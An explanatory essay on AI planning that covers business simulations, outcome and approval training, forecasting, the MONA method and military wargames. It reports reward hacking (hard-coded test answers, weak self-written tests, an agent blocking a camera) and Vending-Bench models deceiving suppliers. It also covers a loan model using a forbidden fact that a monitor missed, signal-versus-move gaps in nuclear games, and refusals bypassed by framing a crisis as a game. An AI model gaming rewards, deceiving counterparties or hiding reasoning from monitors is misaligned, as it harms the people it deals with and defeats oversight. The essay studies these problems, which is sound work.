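All of these simulated companies are much simpler than real ones. The simulation reduces NovaMind's product to a single quality number, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to score ideas for new features. NovaMind also has no regulators and can't raise money from investors. In CEO Arena, all firms sell the same products, and Yan and colleagues leave out financing, hiring and shortages at suppliers. They say nobody has tested whether their results apply to real firms.

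AutoVend has the firmest basis in real data. Shi and colleagues built its customers from the sales records of 99 real vending machines. When they checked the simulation against later sales, its total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. For one machine in one week, the typical error was 47%, compared with 56% for assuming that each machine would keep selling its recent average. They did not check how customers respond to prices, so the estimate that GPT-6.1 Sol lost 109,000 yuan through poor pricing depends on an untested assumption about that response.

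It isn't clear whether these simplifications help or hurt the models. A person who takes over a software firm usually knows the industry, while the agent starts in an invented market with rules it has never seen. But the agent also never faces an event its programmers didn't think of, such as a new law or a rival's lawsuit. The lack of such surprises helps fixed rules too. They work well partly because someone could tune them on the same kind of market, whereas a real company can't try 24 policies over the same 500 days. The three studies also have no scores for human managers, so we can't tell from them whether people would beat the models, or even the rules.

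The simulations also set the goal in advance. CEO-Bench scores only the cash a firm has on the last day, so GPT-5.6 Sol placed second among the models with a firm that had $11.3 million and no customers left. That result would suit an owner who planned to close the company, but one who wanted to keep it going would have to rebuild its customer base.

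## What changes when models are trained on results

A model that runs a simulated company is scored on the company's cash, but that score isn't used to train it. Outcome training would train the model on such scores, while approval training would train it on a judge's opinion of its decisions.

### A program with tests and a memo with a judge

Suppose the lock company wants a program that calculates shipping costs for its website. A programmer has prepared four test orders with known costs: a single lock, a box of ten, a parcel going abroad and an empty order. During outcome training, a model writes several versions of the program, and a computer runs each one on the four orders. A version gets one point if all four costs are right and zero otherwise. A clumsy version that works therefore scores higher than a tidy, well-explained one that crashes on the empty order.

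The company also wants a memo about entering the foreign market. A memo can't be tested by running it on a computer, so in approval training a judge, either a person or a reward model, reads each version and scores it. Suppose the judge gives 8 out of 10 to the six-page plan to launch in month three, and 6 to the half-page plan to wait for the insurers' approval.

The training treats these scores in nearly the same way. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, write out both objectives. Without the technical details, they are

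approval training: maximize E[judge's score of y] − β × D

outcome training: maximize E[checked result of y] − β × D

Here y is the model's answer, and E is the average over the answers it tends to write. D measures how far those answers have drifted from the ones it wrote before this stage, and β sets the penalty for drifting. A model that meets either objective perfectly writes each answer with a probability proportional to

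(old probability of y) × e^(score of y / β)

If the two memos were equally likely before training and β is 1, the two-point lead makes the six-page memo about 7 times (e²) as likely as the other. If β is 0.5, it is about 55 times as likely. The insurers' list can affect this result only if the judge knows about it. In the programming task, a version that crashes on the empty order loses its point even if every reader would have missed the mistake.

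A judge who had sold locks abroad would probably reverse the two scores, so approval training can work well when the judges know the subject. Developers such as DeepSeek also use both kinds of training on one model. Habits learned in programming, such as testing a guess before relying on it, might then carry over to writing memos, but we can't determine from the formulas whether they do.

### Ability that goes unused

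A model may be able to work out what would succeed and still not do so when it acts. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested for this with towers of blocks. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

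where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the model used everything it could do, and 0 means that it did no better than random moves. Because the yardstick is the model's own ability rather than perfect play, a clumsy model can still score 1. The measure therefore separates lack of skill from failure to use it.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks from a set of up to five. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a single measurement is typically off by about 10%. The model can measure as often as it likes, and averaging nine measurements cuts the error to a third. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated every block's height that accurately.

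When a model has five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages about 17.5 cm. Suppose the model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.2 cm, but its towers average only 16.1 cm. It then gains 1.1 cm over random choice when it could gain 2.2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.1/2.2, or 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each. It then built a poor pair of towers using the single measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The length of the conversations did not explain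 the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still much worse than it could have built.

Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. If so, the models were pursuing another goal that their training had rewarded. The experiment can't distinguish this from ordinary carelessness. It also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these models often made up the results of their actions. Such models have since become standard, so the scores are out of date.

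Schmied and colleagues looked at a more specific gap, between what a model calculates and what it then does. Their game has a row of buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own unknown average. The player has 50 presses and must divide them between buttons that have paid well and buttons it knows little about. A well-known rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each button a score. In its common form, the score is

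average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for this button. The second term shrinks as a button becomes familiar. An untried button has an unlimited score, so the rule tries every button before it favors any of them.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to write down this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It worked out the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Even when the analysis in a memo is sound, readers should therefore check whether the recommendation follows from it.

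Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the payoffs they earned. The training rewarded the written reasoning together with the action. Both models' earnings came closer to those of ideal play. The smaller model tried fewer of the buttons partway through training, but more by the end. Giving it an extra point for pressing each untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. At tic-tac-toe, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the smaller model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. It also became able to draw against a strong search program that had beaten it in almost every game before training.

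The researchers conclude that training on results narrows the gap between reasoning and action. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the largest model but trained the two smaller ones. Requiring the largest model to try every button once was a simpler change, and it helped so much that the model nearly matched the upper confidence bound rule. Its main weakness was that it settled on a choice before gathering enough information, like the models that measured each block once. A planner with this habit would write the lock company's memo without asking how insurers in the new country treat foreign locks.

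### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test the ability to judge results more directly. A forecaster gives a probability p for an event, such as a country passing a law by September, and waits for the answer. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

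(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when the forecast p equals the true chance q. A forecaster who says 90% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.09 to the expected score, however convincing the explanation.

At the start of 2026, people were still better forecasters than AI systems. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its community of forecasters by April and its professionals by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own set of questions. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), parity here means no statistically detectable difference. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest had hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second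 and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournament results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. Trading profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but we hear about that account because it is one of the most profitable in Kalshi's history.

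The systems are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked one built by FutureSearch about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections, and how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, the system answered 7% and listed the conditions that would all have to hold, from vaccines against more than 200 viruses to people's willingness to use nasal sprays for a mild illness. The same underlying model could presumably write an encouraging launch plan for the project if asked. This suggests that models have some ability to judge results that an ordinary request for a plan doesn't bring out.

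Developers also improve these systems using past results. They give the system only the information available on an earlier date, have it forecast events that have since happened, and see which instructions would have produced better forecasts. People can't repeat the exercise in this way because they remember what happened. Companies have begun to buy the forecasts for planning. Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

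Choosing between plans requires conditional forecasts, though, and the evidence on those is weaker. The lock company needs to know its likely profit if it launches in month three and if it waits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought that AI systems had improved since but were still behind the best human forecasters.

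Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the company would launch in month three only if the insurers approved its lock early. A forecaster could correctly predict high profits if the company launches in month three, because the early launch would be a sign of early approval. But launching early would not speed up approval, so the company needs a forecast of what its own decision would cause.

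### Pursuing the measure

Training on results can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the shipping task, the model might write a program that lists the four test orders with their correct costs and charges nothing for any other order. This program would earn the full point, so training would make the model more likely to write it, just as it would for a program that really calculates costs. The company would discover the problem when real customers were charged nothing for shipping. Scoring the program on new orders that the model hasn't seen would be an easy fix in this case.

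Models don't always learn such tricks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, mostly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Training can't reinforce a trick the model never tries, so the risk is probably greater for models that are better at finding tricks.

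In recent business simulations, models have raised a measured profit in ways that no honest owner would want. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the year-long simulation with a single vending machine, scores models on their final bank balance. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three new models each ran the business six times, and all three deceived their suppliers.

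| Model | Average final balance | Conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Concealed duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and disputed agreed terms |

The models were instructed to make as much money as possible, so one could argue that they did what they were told. But the bank balance is meant to show how well a model runs a business, and it also counts money the business owes to other people. A real supplier might sue or stop delivering.

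These results show how models behave when they have a target, but not which part of their training caused that behavior. The pattern also varies between models from the same developer. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse, and that it still joined some price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted less. Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

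This sequence is only weak evidence that honesty lowers earnings, because Opus 5.5 also deceived suppliers and earned less than Opus 5. The averages are also imprecise, with a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5. Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without a rule against deception to measure how honesty affects earnings.

Anyone who looked only at the balances would have learned nothing about the suppliers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that as systems become more capable, their success in tests is weaker evidence of what they pursue, because a system with different aims may still find it useful to perform well.

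### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping later results out of the reward for each step. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets hacks that need several steps, such as weakening a test now in order to pass it later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action a in situation s that maximizes

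r(s, a) + E[γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …]

where r is the immediate reward, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judgment by an overseer, who may be a person or a model:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A is the overseer's estimate, made before seeing the results, of how much the action improves the chances of success in the rest of the task. The model can still learn to take steps that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they should help.

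In the MONA programming experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose an easy set and a thorough set both get 0.9 from the judge, but the model's program scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. With γ at 1, ordinary training credits the first step with 1.9 for the easy tests and 1.5 for the thorough ones, so it favors easy tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 0.9 either way, so the reward doesn't favor easy tests.

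The real experiment followed this pattern. The model with ordinary training wrote tests that were correct but too simple and earned high rewards, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests not used in training. The MONA model earned lower rewards but did better on the separate tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start to be a bad programmer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

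In another experiment, a model had to decide on simulated loan applications without using one forbidden fact about the applicant. Its decisions depended on that fact after ordinary training, even though a monitor found no mention of it, but not after training with MONA. In the third experiment, a small grid game, an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to score only once. Agents optimized over many steps with ordinary training learned to block the camera's view and score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

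*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the grid game. In the original team's released data, a neural network with ordinary training hacked the game 91.5% of the time. A network trained with MONA never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA training used a perfect overseer, which real projects won't have, so Heath tried overseers that had learned from examples. His best run produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat at it. It is therefore still unclear whether MONA works with an imperfect learned overseer.

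The overseer's estimate must also stay separate from real results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each case in the loan task and used the result as the approval, the forbidden fact began to influence decisions again. If the overseer waited for the actual final result and rewarded each step based on it, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

Models trained with MONA don't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who judged it as they first did would have given it a low score. The researchers accept this loss because in most real tasks, unlike Go, a strange move may earn a high reward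 only because the reward is flawed. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose reward hacks developers can still mostly detect and correct.

MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as telling the overseer what they want to hear. A model that writes business plans could therefore still be rewarded for plans that only sound plausible. A model trained with MONA can learn to plan only as well as its overseer can predict results. The experts who rated research ideas in advance could hardly tell which would be effective, so with them as overseers, a model would have learned to propose ideas that impress experts.

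Better forecasting would improve oversight. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a prediction market or hire a research team, and an AI forecaster could serve the same purpose. They warn, however, that a good forecaster might correctly predict a high reward without revealing that it would come from a hack. They also describe a compromise that counts actual results for a limited number of steps and uses the overseer's estimate for the rest. For the lock company, the spring sales of the two hundred trial locks would count as a result, and an overseer would estimate what followed. In the grid game, counting more steps generally improved performance but made hacking more likely.

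### Why strategy offers so little to train on

When DeepSeek trained its model on mathematics, it could generate 16 answers to a question and check them all at once. To do the same for market entry, a developer would need 16 similar companies willing to follow 16 different plans, and would then have to wait two years for the results. Even those results would reveal little, because luck affects each one. Suppose one kind of plan succeeds for 60% of companies and another for 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 400 companies on each plan.

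A result also doesn't show which decisions produced it. If a company's profit depended equally on 100 independent decisions, each would account for 1% of the variation in profit, and its correlation with profit would be only 0.1. Rewarding the model for a profitable year would reinforce all 100 decisions, including the bad ones. Competitors and regulations would have changed by the time the results arrived, so the model would be learning how to enter the market as it was two years earlier.

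Simulations provide plenty of results quickly, but a model trained in one can learn its flaws. If the simulated suppliers never sue, the model may learn that unpaid bills don't matter. Past business decisions have real results, but the model may already have read about them, failed companies leave fewer records, and nobody knows how the rejected plans would have turned out. Forecasting questions are another option, since many have answers within months, but a model that predicts events well may not predict the effects of its own decisions well.

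Developers could also reward an early sign of success, such as orders in the first six months. Under the lock company's six-page plan, shops place their first orders in month three, which count as sales. Customers then don't buy the locks because insurers won't accept them until month nine. The half-page plan yields only two hundred trial locks in those first six months. Training on early orders would therefore teach the model to write the six-page plan.

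## Military planning: tactical options and nuclear crisis games

Armed forces have even fewer real results to learn from than companies do. They can rehearse an air strike repeatedly in a simulator, but no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. The evidence on AI planning therefore comes from tactical exercises, where officers can check a plan against known facts about aircraft and weapons, and from crisis games, where the result depends on rules that a researcher wrote.

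### The Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second and third, six companies and an Air Force team built planning software, and the Air Force compared the software's output with courses of action (alternative ways to carry out a mission) produced by military staff.

In DASH-2, staff and software each had to choose the best weapons to use against given targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. But he added that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather.

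The Air Force's account is more favorable to the software. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that it was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, since the staff may have made as many mistakes. Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 solutions to a problem would fail, and an officer checking one solution per minute would need five hours to find them. Unless a program can do the checking, reviewing the plans would take up most of the time saved in writing them.

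DASH-3 used broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action counted as viable and tactically valid. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software took less than a minute and that the best tool reached 97%. These percentages compare the best of several tools with the human participants as a group. The public accounts don't give the average tool's score or the best human team's score.

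Col. John Ohlund, who led the project, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One enlisted participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the real data and had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered much of what they had read. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written instructions so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out.

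The rise to 97% also doesn't show that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake the general described. The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but the public accounts don't name the judges, define "viable", or describe anyone carrying out the plans, even in a simulator. The 97% is therefore best read as a rating before execution. Such a rating should mean more here than it did for research ideas, because an officer can work out whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a route, though it is much harder to judge on paper how the enemy would respond.

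The accounts also don't establish whether the tools were language models. Ohlund mentioned the risk of made-up output from language models that don't know military jargon, so some of the tools may have used such models. But conventional optimization software can also match weapons to targets. DASH is some evidence for using software to propose tactical options, but weak evidence about language models in particular.

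### Military tests of language models

Researchers have tested language models directly on military decisions, with less encouraging results. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, sorts the models' errors by whether they occur in observing the facts, making sense of them or choosing what to do. Models did better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at judging whether a use of force would be proportionate. Some invented rules when they had to justify an action. The paper calls it premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls. It suggests, for example, a separate checker that compares each answer with doctrine and passes doubtful cases to a person.

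*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models and found that they often abandoned military doctrine when the enemy greatly outnumbered their side or had far better technology. They also increasingly ignored legal limits to try to escape unwinnable situations. This is worrying in an adviser because commanders need advice most when they are losing.

In *Age of LLM* (2026), models play a strategy game in which part of the board is hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rules on 1.1% of its attempted moves, and Grok 4.3 on 8.6%. Losing track of the hidden part of the board caused 58% of the illegal moves. The models that most often lost track of it reliably lost their games, but those with the fewest illegal moves didn't always win. As in the block puzzles, a player has to know which moves are possible, but it also has to choose well among them.

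### A turn in a nuclear crisis game

A good choice is much harder to define in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for 21 games with 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a small army, while State Beta has 347 warheads and a very large army.

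One of the seven scenarios is a contest over mineral deposits that lasts 15 turns, and whoever holds more territory at the end gets everything. At the start of each turn, both models write an assessment of the situation, the opponent's credibility and their own judgment, then predict the opponent's next move. In one such game, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn, and Claude predicted another large conventional attack.

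Next, each model writes a signal declaring what it intends to do. It separately chooses its real action, which doesn't have to match the signal, and gives its reasons privately. GPT-5.2 wrote that it had no later turn in which to recover and that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won the game.

The models choose their moves at the same time, and a program works out the result. The side that made the more escalatory move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and both sides lose forces. A move at the nuclear level has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushes it one to three steps higher. Only the side that made the move learns that the extra escalation was an accident. The game ends when one side leads by five points of territory or when time runs out.

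The models choose from descriptions of 30 moves. Each move has a number that the program uses but does not show to the models. The table shows some of the moves.

| Value | Move | Does it involve a nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | No |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis | No |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault | No |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | No |
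| 250 | Test or detonate a weapon far from any target | No |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | Yes |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes | Yes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender | No, a threat |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning | No, a threat |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers | Yes |

### What the 95% counts

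The most widely quoted number from the study is 95%, or 20 of the 21 games, and Payne uses it for two different results. In 95% of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, meaning that each made at least one move of 125 or higher. In 95% of the games, at least one side made a move of 450 or higher, which he labels tactical nuclear use. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give 95% as the share of games in which at least one side signaled, but in Payne's paper that share is 100%.

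Calling every move from 450 upward "use" is also inaccurate, because the moves at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne notes that three times a side threatened a strategic strike when nobody had yet used a tactical weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and no strike followed, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would include a nuclear attack. The counts also include moves that accidents had escalated, so some of the attacks may have been unintended.

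The 95% is a share of games, and the share of individual moves is much smaller. Payne counts 28 moves of 450 or higher before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 moves, or about 11%. There were three all-out attacks on cities. Gemini chose one, in a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose moves of 950 and 725, which accidents turned into all-out attacks.

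### How deadlines changed behavior

Four of the scenarios had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In the other three, the models were told only that a game could last up to 40 turns. The wins and losses below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Average move without a deadline | Average move with a deadline |
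|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2's play differed most between games with and without a deadline. It crossed the 450 mark in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Claude and Gemini made moves of about the same average level in both conditions, so Claude's losses with a deadline came largely from its opponents' behavior. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude led by almost four points on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

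With so few games, a split as uneven as 0–4 and 6–2 would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances of winning. The change in its moves is clearer, but that change has more than one possible cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read about the nuclear taboo and then that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Running each scenario with and without its deadline would separate them.

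The prompts did not dictate the models' moves, however. When Claude was warned of an imminent strike, it noted significant gaps in the intelligence, and its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions.

Payne hypothesizes that approval training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid aggressive answers, setting a high threshold for escalation that certain defeat could overcome. He can't test this without access to OpenAI's training. A 2024 wargame study, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), partly fits the hypothesis. All five of the older models it tested escalated, and the most escalatory was the only one without approval training. But ordinary calculation could also explain GPT-5.2's behavior. Caution keeps options open while more turns remain, but a player who is behind on the last turn of a winner-take-all game has nothing more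 to lose within the game.

### Reasons, signals and moves

The models write their reasons before they choose a move, and the software passes those reasons on to the next step. The reasons can therefore affect the choice, but often they did not. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that it was losing territory because of its restraint, then continued as before. In the button game, Gemma 2 identified the right button and then pressed another. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and in the same turn threatened the enemy's cities.

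In these games, a model's moves did not reliably reflect the risks it had described, so a paragraph about risks can make a military plan look more careful than it is.

Payne also compared the models' signals with their moves. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. At low levels, Claude's moves matched its signals 84% of the time, but when its moves were between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as Claude cunningly building trust on small matters to exploit it on large ones.

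Part of the pattern may come from the scale. A move counts as matching if it is within 50 points of the signal. The conventional moves are mostly ten points apart, so if a model announced that it would recall its ambassador (10) and then sent troops across the border (50), the move would still match the signal. From 250 to 950, neighboring moves are at least 100 points apart, so going one step further counts as a mismatch. The scale does not explain every mismatch, though. On turn 40 of one game, Claude announced that it would move tactical weapons forward (175) but instead threatened the enemy's cities (850).

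In this game, a model also sees its opponent's signal only after both have moved, so a false signal can't mislead anyone about the current turn, although it can affect what the opponent expects later. Payne's most dramatic example of deception is weaker than it looks because the model's signal matched its choice. After 18 turns of mostly restrained play, GPT-5.2 signaled and chose a campaign of tactical strikes (725) on turn 19, and an accident escalated it to an all-out nuclear attack.

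Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent when an escalation was unintended, but no model did. Opponents usually mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression.

### The referee's rules

How much of this behavior did the rules produce? Apart from some exceptions for particular nuclear moves, the program changes territory by

k × (value of own move − value of opponent's move)

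where k is a fixed positive number. Whatever the opponent does, a higher move therefore gains more territory. Escalation does have costs, since both sides lose forces and accidents become possible. But mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose an all-out attack in the same turn, and dead civilians don't affect the score.

One of the exceptions gives a further reason to make the first tactical nuclear strike, although Payne included it so that threats would need backing by action. Until either side has made a tactical strike, the program counts a threat against cities as 350 instead of its full value of 850. Against a conventional attack of 100, the threat therefore leads by 250 points before a tactical strike and by 750 after one.

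Eight of the 30 moves were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. Payne calls this result "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules also help explain it, because they give a player who wants to win little reason to concede. All eight concessions have negative values, so they lose territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much. According to the scenario texts, a state that backs down will also lose its allies or invite new challenges.

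The rules can't explain everything, because the models didn't see the numbers and behaved very differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 held back for dozens of turns while it lost territory. When it played against itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and after 40 turns one side led by 0.48 points.

Payne describes GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games as apparently "pathologically passive". The score counts territory, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of those games against other models. A government that would rather lose a disputed region than see a nuclear weapon used might consider the 40-turn standoff the best result of the tournament, so a model that scores well may serve a real country's goals poorly.

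The findings on deterrence have the same problem. After a move of 450 or higher, the opponent backed down in only 4 of 28 cases. Conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") led to a step down in 77 of 285 cases (27%). Real leaders may react differently to the prospect of a nuclear strike, because they and their families could die in it. *Age of LLM* withdrew its earlier description of its results as a "failure of deterrence".

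### What the games can be compared with

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared older models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, it showed that the models were significantly more aggressive and that small changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

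Even if models were compared with people playing the same game, nobody could compare either group with leaders in a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie, who both work on nuclear wargames, accept that games played by models can teach us about models. But they think it is a mistake to substitute these for wargames with people, which are mainly meant to study how people reason under pressure. Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*. Human players forget things, hold grudges and care about survival, and Cohen doubts that a model will ever replace them in the open-ended discussion games that professionals run.

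Panda and Reddie also suggest that the escalation comes from the models' training text. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts secret. A model trained on published text would therefore get a distorted picture. This explanation is plausible, and would mean that the models' moves resemble strategists' writing more than leaders' behavior, but nobody has tested it by changing the training text.

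Presenting a decision as a game can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model would tell an official who asks directly. An official could also get around a refusal by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

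The study then varies only the language of the prompt. This is a version of the test with changed facts, except that here the advice on a nuclear strike should stay the same, whether the prompt is in English or Japanese.

Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 unclassified studies and argue that language models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. They report that military organizations already use the models in wargames to explore the consequences of real decisions, which they conclude makes research on safety and on explaining the models' output more urgent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) goes further and argues that until researchers understand how the models fail, nobody can say which military uses suit them, if any do.

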